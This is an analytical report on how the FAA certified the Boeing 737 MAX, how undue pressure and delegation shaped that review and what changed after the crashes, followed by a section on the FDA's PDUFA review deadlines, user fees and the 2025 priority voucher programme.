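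Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis of MCAS after the redesign. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not consistently updated the safety assessments it gave the FAA, and that none of the certification documents evaluated MCAS as a complete function. Information about it was scattered across many documents. Curtis Ewbank, a former Boeing engineer who spoke to the Senate committee, called this a "slice and dice" approach. Reviewers who have already studied an earlier version can easily miss a late change when nobody is required to restart the review.

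Boeing had another chance to notice the problem during a test flight in June 2016, when MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to adjust the stabiliser. An authorised representative raised concerns about what bad sensor data could do. Colleagues, particularly Boeing's test pilots, discounted these concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. Another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, but said that a pilot who fought MCAS could gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position. This happened on both flights that crashed.

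Boeing also left most pilots without a warning that the two sensors disagreed. This alert was supposed to be standard, but Boeing had approved software that made it work only on aircraft with an optional display, so it did not work on more than 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, and an authorised representative consented to its plan to wait until 2020 to correct it. Boeing did not tell the FAA or its customers until after the Lion Air crash, when it had already delivered about 200 aircraft without a working alert. The FAA said its safety rules did not require the alert, but that Boeing had to install a working one because it was part of the approved design.

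### What Boeing expected of pilots

In its hazard assessment, Boeing treated the failure of a single sensor as acceptable because it assumed that a pilot who felt heavy forces on the controls would immediately adjust the stabiliser to relieve them. Boeing took this assumption from FAA guidance and used it on other models too, so a federal engineer applying the same guidance might well have accepted it.

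But a faulty sensor also set off several other warnings, which made the problem harder to identify. In December 2018 Boeing told the FAA that before certification it had not used a simulator to test how a crew would cope with the combined effects of the failures that could trigger MCAS. The 2012 simulator trial had already suggested that Boeing's expectations were too optimistic.

A flight the day before the Lion Air crash shows that pilots could save the aircraft. The same jet had the same problem, and a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit recognised what the stabiliser was doing. The crew used two switches to cut off the stabiliser's electric power and landed safely. The captain reported several warnings afterwards but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know how their colleagues had solved the problem. MCAS activated more than 20 times on the flight that crashed.

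Some critics blamed the airlines and their crews. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and investigators rejected photographs its mechanic offered as proof that the sensor had been repaired. Three of the four pilots had between 4,200 and 5,500 hours on 737s, while the Ethiopian first officer had 207. Better maintenance or a more complete logbook might have prevented the first crash. But an airliner has to be safe with the crews and mechanics who will fly and maintain it, and Boeing had withheld the information these pilots most needed.

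### How much pressure the authorised staff felt

In aviation, "undue pressure" means interference by a manufacturer with employees who act for the regulator. The best-known evidence of it at Boeing is an internal survey of authorised representatives from November 2016, which a whistleblower gave to the House committee. An FAA contractor surveyed the agency's own aviation safety staff a few years later, and reported the results in draft in February 2020:

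| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's authorised representatives | They perceived undue pressure | 39% |
| Boeing's authorised representatives | They worried about consequences if they reported it | 29% |
| FAA aviation safety staff | They thought nobody would address safety concerns | 49% |
| FAA aviation safety staff | They thought fear of retribution kept some employees silent | 34% |
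| FAA certification staff | They thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately | 54% |
| FAA certification staff | They thought outside influence on the agency affected safety | 56% |

Boeing's survey is the stronger evidence because it was conducted before the crashes, so hindsight could not have affected the answers. FAA employees answered their survey after both crashes, when the agency was being widely criticised, which may have made their answers harsher. However, the 39% in Boeing's survey is a share of those who responded. People with a complaint may have been more willing to answer, and those most afraid of their managers may have been less willing. The survey also covered Boeing's authorised representatives generally, so it does not show how many felt pressure over the MAX, let alone over MCAS.

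The Joint Authorities Technical Review heard of signs of undue pressure on authorised staff working on the MAX. By 2015, the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, and in some of them it found that authorised staff had defended the company's interests. Boeing settled them for an initial $12 million and agreed that the two most senior people in its certification unit would not advocate for the company. Boeing made more than $80 billion in gross profit over the five years in which most of the violations occurred, so the payment alone was unlikely to change much.

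None of this shows that anyone ordered a representative to hide facts about MCAS. Representatives did raise concerns with their colleagues, which suggests that they felt free to speak inside the company. Taking a concern to the FAA was a bigger step, and nothing required it. The House committee documented four instances in which representatives failed to look after the FAA's interests, but acknowledged that not all four broke FAA rules or guidance.

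### Whether delegation was to blame

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that excessive delegation had weakened the FAA's oversight. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, often in severe language, accusing Boeing of a "culture of concealment". But the report's central findings rest on emails, minutes and test records that Boeing produced, and on interviews with the programme's managers.

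The Joint Authorities Technical Review was more cautious. The FAA commissioned it, and its members came from NASA, nine foreign aviation authorities and the FAA itself, though none of the FAA's members had worked on the MAX. The team agreed with the committee that the FAA knew too little about MCAS, was short of experienced staff and had not made an independent assessment. According to Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019), it also found that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators about MCAS. But the team wrote that, with adequate FAA oversight, the extent of delegation "does not in itself compromise safety". The inspector general's staffing figures help reconcile the two views, because an office with one specialist for every 60 authorised engineers could hardly provide such oversight.

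The FAA made several of the worst decisions about MCAS itself, rather than delegating them to Boeing's staff. Its officials agreed to remove MCAS from the manual and accepted training without a simulator, and the agency was also responsible for checking Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would react. In these cases the FAA decided badly because it lacked information that Boeing had. Taking back more findings of compliance from Boeing's staff would not have given the agency that information unless its engineers had also learned about the redesign and the simulator trial.

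However, people acting for the FAA already had much of this information. At least four authorised representatives knew about the simulator result, and others had asked about the single sensor and bad data. If they had reported directly to FAA engineers, as designated engineers once did, some of this information would probably have reached the agency. Their silence shows a serious fault in how the FAA delegated work to Boeing. Congress, in a law passed in December 2020, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review both tried to improve contact between the representatives and FAA engineers.

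Opinions differ on whether a new certificate would have exposed MCAS to a broader review. A range of experts consistently told a special committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation that it would not have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because the amended certificate had let Boeing avoid newer rules, including those on crew alerts. The international team found that the FAA had followed its process for modified aircraft, but that the process handled individual changes better than their combined effects.

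It is also unclear what the FAA would have done with better information. Its managers had overruled their own specialists about the MAX's rudder cables, so direct federal review did not guarantee that a specialist's objection would succeed. After the Lion Air crash, the agency learned what MCAS could do, and in December 2018 its staff estimated that without a correction the MAX could have 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. If the fleet flew for 30 years, that would average one every two years, and officials may have thought the risk acceptable for the few months Boeing needed to change the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying and said it lacked the data to justify grounding it. It grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

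## What changed in aircraft certification after the 737 MAX

In December 2020, 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash, the U.S. Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act* (2020). The Act still let manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on the FAA's behalf, but it gave the agency more control over who those employees were and more information about the designs. It dealt mainly with how the FAA reviews a design, but Boeing's next serious failure, in January 2024, was a manufacturing mistake.

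### What the 2020 Act requires

Several provisions correspond to particular failures in the MAX review:

| What happened with the MAX | What the Act requires |
|---|---|
| Boeing did not tell the FAA officials who handled the pilots' manual that it had made MCAS stronger | Manufacturers must disclose how a system works and can fail if it can change the flight path without a pilot's command, and must report later changes |
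| Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual | Manuals must describe such systems and explain what to do when they fail |
| Boeing did not repeat its failure analysis after the redesign | The FAA must make manufacturers update their safety assessments after each significant change |
| Boeing relied on an untested assumption about how pilots would react | The FAA must check assumptions about human behaviour before it delegates findings on a critical system |
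| Boeing promised Southwest a discount if pilots needed simulator training | Manufacturers may not offer such rebates before the FAA has decided on training |

The disclosure rule also covers any failure that the manufacturer has concluded would be catastrophic. Boeing had claimed that it did not have to share the simulator trial its own test pilot called catastrophic, a claim that would be much harder to defend now. The FAA can fine a company up to $1 million for each knowing violation, which is small compared with the almost $400 million that the promise to Southwest alone could have cost Boeing.

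Since January 2022, Boeing has needed the FAA's approval for each new member of the company unit that acts on the agency's behalf. The FAA must also assign its own specialists to advise the members and monitor their work, and nobody may stop a member from talking to FAA staff. This restores some of the direct contact that the FAA gave up when it began supervising the unit as a whole. But members must report interference to an office at Boeing, which investigates and then informs the FAA.

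The Act made it illegal for a supervisor to interfere with a member's work for the FAA. It defines interference as "blatant or egregious" statements or behaviour, such as threats, or as other duties that conflict with that work. This clearly covers a manager who threatens a member for refusing to sign, but it may not cover one who quietly passes the member over for promotion a year later.

Congress also tried to reduce schedule pressure inside the FAA by banning bonuses for employees who meet certification deadlines. But under the same Act, any major step that misses an agreed date goes automatically to managers at the FAA and the manufacturer. This can keep a dispute from dragging on for months, though it may also encourage reviewers to settle before the date.

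### What Boeing's employees told the expert panel

The Act gave the FAA 30 days to convene a panel of experts on delegated certification, but the panel first met on 1 March 2023, more than two years late. Its report, the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, followed in February 2024 and drew on more than 250 interviews, seven surveys and over 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. The panel required Boeing to demonstrate its commitment to safety, and found gaps.

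Boeing had reorganised the unit so that its members reported to new supervisors rather than to the managers whose designs they judged. The panel thought this had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, especially in decisions about pay and layoffs. Some engineers in the unit had little or no contact with their new supervisors and still reported to the old ones. Boeing's written procedures still described the old structure. Some members said managers had treated them differently or changed their assignments after they raised concerns about interference.

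Boeing employees in general had similar doubts. They did not trust Speak Up, the reporting system the company set up in 2019, to keep them anonymous, and preferred to raise concerns with their managers. The panel could not verify that anyone recorded and resolved those concerns systematically. A manager could also end up investigating a complaint from within their own reporting chain. The panel asked Boeing for measurements showing whether its efforts to protect the unit's independence had worked, but Boeing had none.

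FAA staff described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and Boeing's authorised employees, without consulting either group. Better protection for those employees would not have helped in these cases.

The panel did not report what share of authorised employees still felt pressure, so nobody can compare its findings with the 39% in Boeing's 2016 survey. The findings still deserve considerable weight. The Act called for 24 panel members, including people from unions, airlines and other companies with delegated authority, and each recommendation needed the support of 18. In September 2024 the FAA accepted all 53 recommendations, according to the FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), and 44 of them were for Boeing alone.

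Many of these recommendations concerned Boeing's safety management system, a set of company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks. Senator Maria Cantwell pointed out at a hearing in April 2024 that Boeing had agreed in a 2015 settlement with the FAA to adopt one. About eight years after the settlement, the panel found that many employees did not know what the system was for and doubted that it would last.

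### Pressure to sign after the ban

In August 2020, a few months before Congress passed the Act, the FAA (2020) proposed fines of $1.25 million because managers at Boeing's South Carolina plant had allegedly put undue pressure on authorised employees. Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes Fine of $1.25M on Boeing for Pressuring Workers* (2020) reports that the FAA alleged managers had harassed people to make them inspect aircraft faster and threatened to replace them. A manager who had reported undue pressure was denied an interview for a promotion. American Machinist reported that the incidents took place between September 2018 and February 2020, and that the FAA concluded the authorised employees had done their duty anyway.

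The ban on interference did not end it. In September 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations at Boeing between September 2023 and February 2024. It found that a Boeing employee from outside the unit had pressed a unit member to sign off on a 737 MAX so that Boeing could meet its delivery schedule. The member had already determined that the aircraft did not meet the standards. Boeing said it was reviewing the proposal and noted that it had adopted a new safety and quality plan in 2024, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

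This is unusually direct evidence of schedule pressure being applied to a safety decision. It does not show how common such pressure was, and a case may come to light because people have become more willing to report it. The member had at least reached the right conclusion, but the FAA did not announce whether the member stuck to it under the pressure.

The fine also covered hundreds of quality violations, and the FAA said it had used its full legal authority. But the total was only about a quarter of the profit that Moody's had estimated Boeing would make on a single MAX. If the penalty for hurrying is less than one late delivery could cost, it will do little to change a manager's priorities.

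### The missing bolts and the last signature

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit doorway blew off an almost new Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four key bolts were missing. The FAA grounded the MAX 9 for two weeks and limited Boeing to building 38 MAXs a month, according to Claims Journal's *FAA Proposes to Fine Boeing $3.1M Over Widespread Safety Violations* (2025).

At the time, the FAA itself was inspecting every finished MAX before delivery. Each new aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it is safe to operate. Authorised Boeing employees used to issue these certificates, but the FAA took over for the MAX in 2019 and, because of production problems, for the 787 in 2022. The FAA must therefore have certified the Alaska Airlines jet while its bolts were missing.

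Federal inspectors did catch other faults at this stage. Boeing's 2025 fine was partly for presenting two aircraft for certificates when they were not fit to fly. But an inspector who sees only the finished aircraft may not be able to check work that later assembly has covered up. Taking the final sign-off away from Boeing removed one opportunity for pressure but did not ensure that the factory had built the aircraft correctly.

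The production limit acted on the schedule more directly. Under it, Boeing could not deliver more aircraft by assembling them faster, so its managers had less to gain from hurrying. The Rogers Commission had wanted something similar when it told NASA to match its flight rate to its resources, but NASA was supposed to set its own limit, while the FAA imposed one on Boeing. In late 2025 the FAA raised the limit to 42 aircraft a month (Reuters, *Boeing gets nod to start next phase of 777X certification trials*, 2025).

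The FAA had also begun to let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again. From 29 September 2025, Boeing could issue them for some MAXs and 787s in alternate weeks, which freed federal inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly (FAA, 2025). The FAA announced this two weeks after proposing the fine for pressure on an authorised employee. In July 2026, it returned the job to Boeing in full, because inspections over eight months had produced comparable findings whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates (FAA, 2026).

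Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test Boeing. Both groups inspected aircraft from the same factories during the same months, so a general rise or fall in quality would have affected both groups' results about equally. But Boeing knew that the FAA was comparing the results, and its inspectors may behave differently when the FAA stops comparing. The FAA also published no figures, so outsiders cannot tell how large a difference would have to be for the test to detect it.

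The trial could not reveal much about rare mistakes. At 42 MAXs a month, Boeing would have certified about half, or roughly 170, in eight months. If its inspectors missed a serious fault on one aircraft in every 200, there would be a 43% chance that they missed none during the trial.

The FAA also had reasons besides safety to let Boeing certify its own jets again. Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) called Boeing's progress on quality and regulators' trust crucial to raising production. The Trump administration had made the company a focus of its plans to revive American manufacturing, according to The Independent's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. Even so, given what the final inspection missed in 2024, moving inspectors to earlier stages of production may well do more for safety than having them sign the certificates.

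### The deadline that Congress moved

Under the 2020 Act, the FAA could not certify a new airliner design from 27 December 2022 unless its crew-alerting system separated urgent warnings from less serious messages and helped pilots decide what to deal with first. Boeing had avoided a similar requirement on the original MAX. The rule applied to any design still awaiting approval, so Boeing had a two-year deadline to finish certifying the small MAX 7 and the large MAX 10 with the old system.

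Neither was ready in time. On 29 December, two days after the deadline, Congress changed the rule as part of a large spending law. The new terms, now in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, exempt any design whose manufacturer applied for certification before 27 December 2020. In return, Boeing has to add to every MAX, at its own expense, an additional source of angle-of-attack data and a way for pilots to shut off false stall and overspeed warnings.

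The exchange had advantages. The original rule would have covered only the two new models, leaving hundreds of MAX 8s and 9s with the old system. The added features also address the faults behind the crashes more directly. When two sensors disagree, the crew may not know which is correct, and a third source can help them decide.

But Congress mainly turned a likely improvement into a legal requirement, and in exchange it gave up a more thorough redesign of the alerts. European regulators had already required the angle-of-attack system on the MAX 10, according to AirInsight. Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX* reported that many people had considered the fleet-wide upgrades "a foregone conclusion".

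The timetable for the upgrades is also poorly designed, because it started only when the FAA certified the MAX 10, on 20 October 2026. New MAXs must have the features from October 2027, and airlines have until October 2029 to fit them to existing ones, more than ten years after the second crash. If the FAA had certified the MAX 10 at the end of 2022, airlines would have had to finish by the end of 2025. Every delay to the MAX 10 therefore postponed a safety improvement on aircraft already in service. Congress could have avoided this by setting a calendar date for the existing fleet.

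The original deadline had a different flaw. It was meant to make manufacturers adopt a safer design, but it also rewarded those that got an older design approved in time. As the date approached, an extra month of review could cost Boeing more, which gave the company more reason to press the FAA to finish its safety review quickly.

The FAA did not rush to meet the December 2022 deadline. In 2023, it emerged that the anti-ice system on the MAX's engines could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. Boeing had to redesign the system before the FAA would certify either model. If the FAA had approved them by the deadline, airlines might have been flying both when the problem was discovered.

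Congress's revised rule removes the incentive to rush by basing the standard on the application date, which a manufacturer cannot change. But an old application keeps the old standard no matter how long the review takes. The two remaining MAX models received their certificates almost four years after the original deadline, without the alerting system that Congress had first required.

### How the FAA reviewed the last two MAX models

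The clearest change since the crashes is the FAA's more direct role in certification. Before certifying the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026, the FAA (2026) itself performed or directly reviewed much of the work on flight controls, safety assessments and pilots' likely behaviour, areas in which it had known too little about MCAS. It also required changes to the flight-control software and crew alerts. The review took about five years for the first MAX and more than eight for the MAX 7, though some of the MAX 7's time went on redesigning the anti-ice system.

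The 2020 Act only partly explains the FAA's closer scrutiny. The FAA had begun certifying individual MAXs a year before the Act passed, and after 346 deaths it would probably have examined the next models more closely under the old law. The Act did give the agency stronger grounds to demand information and to make important findings itself rather than delegate them.

A comparable change at Boeing is harder to find. The company reorganised its unit, trained employees and introduced a new way to report concerns, yet in 2024 the panel still found people who feared retaliation, and the FAA found an employee being pushed to approve an aircraft so that Boeing could meet a delivery date. The inspection results in 2026 are more encouraging, but Boeing achieved them under close supervision, and they concern the quality of finished aircraft, not whether an engineer can now object to a design without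 harming their career.

In September 2026, Boeing disclosed a fault in the latest version of the MAX's navigation software, which threatened to delay the MAX 10's certification again. Airlines had more than 1,500 MAX 10s on order, so there was plenty of commercial pressure to approve it, but this time the FAA knew about the fault before certifying the aircraft. It decided that the fault was not a safety concern and certified the MAX 10 the next month without requiring a correction, according to Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026).

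## How the FDA's review clock works and how it has been revised

Drug companies pay the FDA fees, and the agency commits to deciding most of their applications by a set date. This arrangement was almost thirty years old when Congress, after the 737 MAX crashes, banned bonuses for FAA employees for meeting certification deadlines. At NASA and Boeing, the pressure started with the organisations that built or flew the product and spread to the people checking it. The FDA's deadlines put pressure directly on the regulator, because a drug company has usually finished its main trials by the time it applies.

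### The bargain of 1992

A company may sell a new drug in the United States only after the FDA has found it safe and effective for its intended use. In 1992 the agency took more than 29 months on average to review an application, and 70% of new medicines won approval in another country first, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). The Chamber is a business lobby with an interest in fast reviews, but many patients wanted them too. AIDS activists demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters in Maryland in October 1988, when the agency had approved only one drug against HIV.

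The patients' argument also applies to other diseases. If a new drug would prevent 1,200 deaths a year, each month of review means about 100 more deaths. Nobody can identify the people the drug would have saved, but patients harmed by an approved drug can be identified, and they or their families can sue. Reviewers can therefore expect more blame for approving a bad drug than for delaying a good one, and a deadline can offset the resulting bias towards delay. Delays at NASA and Boeing mostly lost them money and customers, so neither could justify haste in this way. However, an extra month of review can also save lives if it reveals a serious side effect, so the argument does not determine how long a review should take.

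Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. According to Holland & Knight's *FDA User Fee Act Reauthorization* (2026), the FDA would collect fees from companies, on top of its money from Congress, to hire more reviewers, and in return it would meet performance goals. By 1997 it was to decide 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of applications for priority drugs, which promise a significant improvement in treating a serious condition, within six months. The last day of the review period is the goal date. When Congress renewed the law in 1997, the FDA agreed to shorten the standard period to ten months over the next five years.

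The Chamber puts today's median approval time at 12 months for standard applications and 8 months for priority ones. It also reports that about 70% of new medicines are now approved first in the United States. The 1992 figure is an average, which a few very slow reviews raise more than they would a median, so the comparison slightly overstates the fall, but the fall is far too large for that to explain. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement came from the deadlines rather than the extra reviewers.

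In its *Performance Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025, the FDA says it achieved the faster reviews "without compromising its rigorous standards". Researchers have tested that claim against the later safety records of approved drugs.

### From submission to goal date

The current clock is longer than its name implies. For a drug whose active ingredient the FDA has never approved before, the ten or six months start only after a 60-day filing period. HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Proposes PDUFA VIII and GDUFA IV Changes* (2026) reports that the FDA plans to keep these periods, and the 90% target, until 2032. Counted from the day the company submits its application, a review runs roughly like this:

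| Step | Standard drug | Priority drug |
|---|---|---|
| FDA accepts the application for review, and the clock starts | Month 2 | Month 2 |
| Review team holds its mid-cycle meeting | About month 7 | About month 5 |
| Outside advisers meet, if the FDA consults them | By about month 9 | By about month 6 |
| Goal date | Month 12 | Month 8 |

During the filing period, FDA staff check that the application is complete enough to review, and they can refuse to accept it. Doctors, statisticians, chemists and other specialists then study the trial results and the manufacturing plans, and inspectors may visit the factory. At the mid-cycle meeting, the reviewers compare their findings. They then tell the company about any serious problems while it still has time to respond. The FDA may also put questions to an advisory committee, a panel of outside experts who discuss the drug in public and usually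 vote, but it does not have to follow their advice.

By the goal date the FDA sends either an approval or a "complete response letter", which refuses approval and lists what the company must correct. In the first round, the FDA approved 76% of the priority applications and 68% of the standard ones filed in the 2024 fiscal year, according to preliminary figures in its performance report. A company that is refused can resubmit, which starts a new clock of two or six months, depending on how much new material the FDA has to review.

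The FDA meets its review goal whether it approves or refuses a drug, so a team with a serious unanswered question does not have to approve the drug to be on time. But the FDA must give reasons for a refusal, and the company may then wait many months for another decision. This puts a reviewer with a vague doubt and two weeks left in a difficult position, even though the law always places the burden of proof on the company.

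If the company submits major new data or analyses during the review, the FDA may extend the goal date once, by three months. The extension can keep late material from cutting into review time, but it lasts three months whether the material needs one month's work or five.

### When the FDA misses the date

If the FDA misses its goal date for a drug, the review continues, although many people believe the drug is approved automatically. The company cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it. The agency keeps the fee. It must report its performance to Congress every year, with a plan to correct its failures, and it can expect complaints from the company and its investors.

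Under a 1938 law, a new drug application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the agency, received an application for the sedative thalidomide and considered the evidence of its safety inadequate. She repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time, while the company pressed her for approval. Doctors abroad then discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects. In 1962 Congress changed the law to require FDA approval for every new drug, so a drug could no longer reach the market just because its review was slow.

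Permission is still automatic at an earlier stage, which may add to the confusion. A company can begin testing a drug in people 30 days after notifying the FDA, unless the agency orders it to wait.

The FDA rarely misses its most important deadlines. For submissions received in the 2024 fiscal year, it met all ten of its review goals, each of which was to decide 90% of one type of submission on time. When it compiled the figures for 2025, it was meeting eight of these goals and could no longer meet the other two, though it had so far decided every application for a new molecule on time. It met only 25 of its 32 procedural goals for 2024, which cover tasks such as arranging meetings with companies and answering their questions. Managers who are short of staff may be protecting the review deadlines at the expense of other commitments, although this can't be established from the figures alone.

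### What Congress added to the clock

Congress has renewed the law about every five years, in 1997, 2002, 2007, 2012, 2017 and 2022, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background* (2026) by BIO, a trade association for biotechnology companies. Several renewals changed more than the fees, and some fixed weaknesses in the original bargain.

At first, the FDA could spend the fees only on reviewing applications, not on monitoring drugs already on sale. Trials before approval usually involve a few thousand people, so they often miss a side effect that harms one patient in 10,000. Doctors discover such effects only once many more people take the drug. The FDA was therefore approving drugs sooner without any extra money to detect these side effects. In 2002 Congress let it use some of the fees for this purpose, but only for up to three years after a drug's approval.

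The FDA also had little power over a drug after approving it. It could ask a company to run another trial or add a warning to the label, but if the company refused or delayed, the agency's main threat was to take the drug off the market. Officials were reluctant to do that to a drug that helped many patients. In 2004 Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx after a trial confirmed that the drug raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, and Congress came under pressure to act.

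The 2007 renewal gave the FDA powers stronger than a request but short of a ban. It could now order a company to study a suspected risk after approval or to change the safety information on a label. It could also require a risk management plan, which might, for example, allow only specially trained doctors to prescribe a drug. Congress removed the three-year limit on using fees for safety monitoring and added $225 million in fees for it over five years. It also told the FDA to build a system for detecting side effects in the records of insurers and hospitals, which became known as Sentinel.

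These powers made the deadline less dangerous, because a reviewer who still has a doubt can approve the drug on condition that the company investigates further. They also made it easier to postpone hard questions until after approval. A company already selling its drug has less reason to finish a study quickly than one that cannot sell the drug until the study is done.

The 2012 renewal gave reviewers two more months for new molecules by starting the clock after the 60-day filing period instead of when the company submits its application. A standard review of a new molecule is thus back to 12 months from submission, as in 1992, although people in the industry still call it a ten-month review. The FDA also agreed to hold extra meetings with the company midway through the review and near the end. The negotiators hoped that more time and earlier warnings would let companies correct problems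 before the goal date and avoid a second round of review.

Safety monitoring still has no deadlines like those for new applications. The FDA acknowledges in its performance report that the PDUFA goals do not capture its continuing safety work on drugs already on sale. An understaffed office has good reason to do first whatever it must report to Congress. More money for monitoring helps with this only if managers do not move the staff to urgent applications.

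### Stopping the clock in Europe

The European Medicines Agency, which evaluates drugs for the European Union, has 210 days to assess a standard application, counting only the days on which its experts are working. On day 120 it sends the company a list of questions and stops the clock until the answers arrive, typically about three months later. If some points remain open on day 180, it can stop the clock again. The European Commission then makes the formal decision, and the whole process usually takes more than a year.

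A clock stop pauses the review deadline while a company answers questions, so the company's delays don't reduce the reviewers' time. Under the American system, a company that takes six weeks to answer a question uses up six weeks of the reviewers' time, unless its answer is substantial enough to justify the three-month extension. The FDA's nearest equivalent to a clock stop is to refuse the application and wait for the company to resubmit it, which is a drastic way to get more time.

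Under the European arrangement, patients also wait through the days that the agency does not count, and the date of a decision is harder to predict. Reviewers could in theory ask questions merely to gain time, but they cannot do so whenever they fall behind, because the clock normally stops only at set points.

The FDA and the industry have proposed a narrow version of a clock stop for 2028 to 2032. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026), if inspectors find faults at a factory that could lead to a refusal, the FDA would tell the company, which could then ask for a meeting about its corrections. The FDA could extend the goal date by three months to allow for this, again only once. The Chamber of Commerce calls manufacturing problems a leading cause of refusals, even for drugs with strong trial results. For those drugs, three more months could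 spare the company and the FDA a second round without shortening any review.

### Whether the fees make the FDA less independent

In fiscal year 2025, a company paid the FDA $4.3 million to submit an application with clinical data, plus an annual fee of just over $400,000. User fees of all kinds supply about half of the FDA's budget, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*, so the agency relies on money from the companies it reviews. NASA's safety staff had a similar problem, since the programmes they checked paid for much of their work.

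But a drug company has much less control over its reviewers than a shuttle manager had over the safety office. It owes the application fee whether or not the FDA approves the drug, and it cannot pay for a less thorough review. The FDA sets its fee rates each year to raise a total fixed under the law, so refusing a drug does not reduce the agency's income. In BioSpace's *Rare disease reform, CMC risk, reshoring US trials top of mind*, regulatory consultant Steven Grossman says, "It buys timely reviews and more FDA reviewers. It does not buy yes," and the first-round refusals support him.

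The industry as a whole has more influence, because it negotiates the goals that come with the money. Congress also requires the FDA to consult the public, and the agency's *PDUFA Reauthorization Performance Goals and Procedures Fiscal Years 2023 Through 2027* describes the current goals as resulting from discussions with both. But the two groups do not take part on equal terms. Minutes published by the FDA (2026) show that consumer advocates heard an overview of the next agreement in April 2026, when it was already a proposal. They raised concerns about public health outcomes and asked for independent researchers to have access to data. A month later, the FDA (2026) told patient and consumer groups that its negotiations with the industry had ended.

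The fees therefore probably affect which tasks the FDA does quickly more than whether it approves a particular drug. If Congress provided all of the FDA's funding, the agency would be more independent of the industry, but elected officials can also press for quick approvals, and in 2025 they pushed for a much tighter timetable.

### Reviews in one or two months

In June 2025 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, announced the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher, whose recipients could expect a decision one to two months after submitting a complete application. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA's New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the program's priorities included answering a public health crisis, making drugs more affordable and moving drug manufacturing to the United States. Affordability and manufacturing location have nothing to do with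 how long it takes to establish that a drug is safe.

The FDA decided its first four approvals under the programme within two months. One was for a combination of two cancer drugs, Tecvayli and Darzalex, which had cut the risk of death by 54% in a late-stage trial of patients with multiple myeloma. Results like this are the strongest argument patients have for faster review. But reviewers already knew both drugs, as well as two of the other products, a higher dose of the weight-loss drug Wegovy and a form of an antibiotic first approved in 2002, so the speed of these decisions is a poor guide to how fast the FDA can review a new drug. Later approvals included a new weight-loss pill and a gene therapy for hearing loss, and any rare side effects of these will take years of use to emerge.

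Reviewers usually work on several applications at once, so the FDA can finish one much sooner, without spending fewer hours on it, by making the others wait. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre for many years, thought the vouchers penalised the review staff and probably "all other applications that are before the agency", according to Bloomberg Law's *Former FDA Drug Chief Warns About Focus on Speed in Voucher Plan*. Peter Stein, a former head of the FDA's new-drugs office, called the timetable almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", as reported in RAPS's *DIA: Former OND head criticizes CNPV program*.

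The FDA and unnamed members of its staff also gave different accounts of who made the decisions. According to the FDA's web page on the *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program*, review teams reach independent recommendations and discuss them with a council of senior officials. The responsible centre within the FDA then decides in its normal way. In the Associated Press' *FDA's new expedited drug program raises legal questions and concerns*, the staff said that reviewers had heard little about how the programme worked and that senior officials were unsure who had the legal authority to sign its approvals. Previously, scientists and their immediate supervisors had nearly always signed approvals.

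Richard Pazdur, who led the FDA's reviews of cancer drugs for many years, went further. *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program Reflects US FDA Review Politicization, Pazdur Says* (Sutter, 2026) reports his view that the firewall between political appointees and review decisions had been breached. Former officials may be inclined to defend the system they ran, and staff who talk to reporters may be unusually unhappy, but the FDA itself later confirmed one case of interference. In June 2026 the acting head of its drug centre, Michael Davis, acknowledged in a memo that a former acting head, Tracy Beth Høeg, had interfered in the review of the diabetes drug Tzield. Its maker, Sanofi, had reportedly asked the FDA to revoke the drug's voucher, according to BioSpace's *FDA's new voucher program hints at broader policy agenda, making many 'uncomfortable'*. Sanofi had apparently decided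 that a faster review was not worth the interference.

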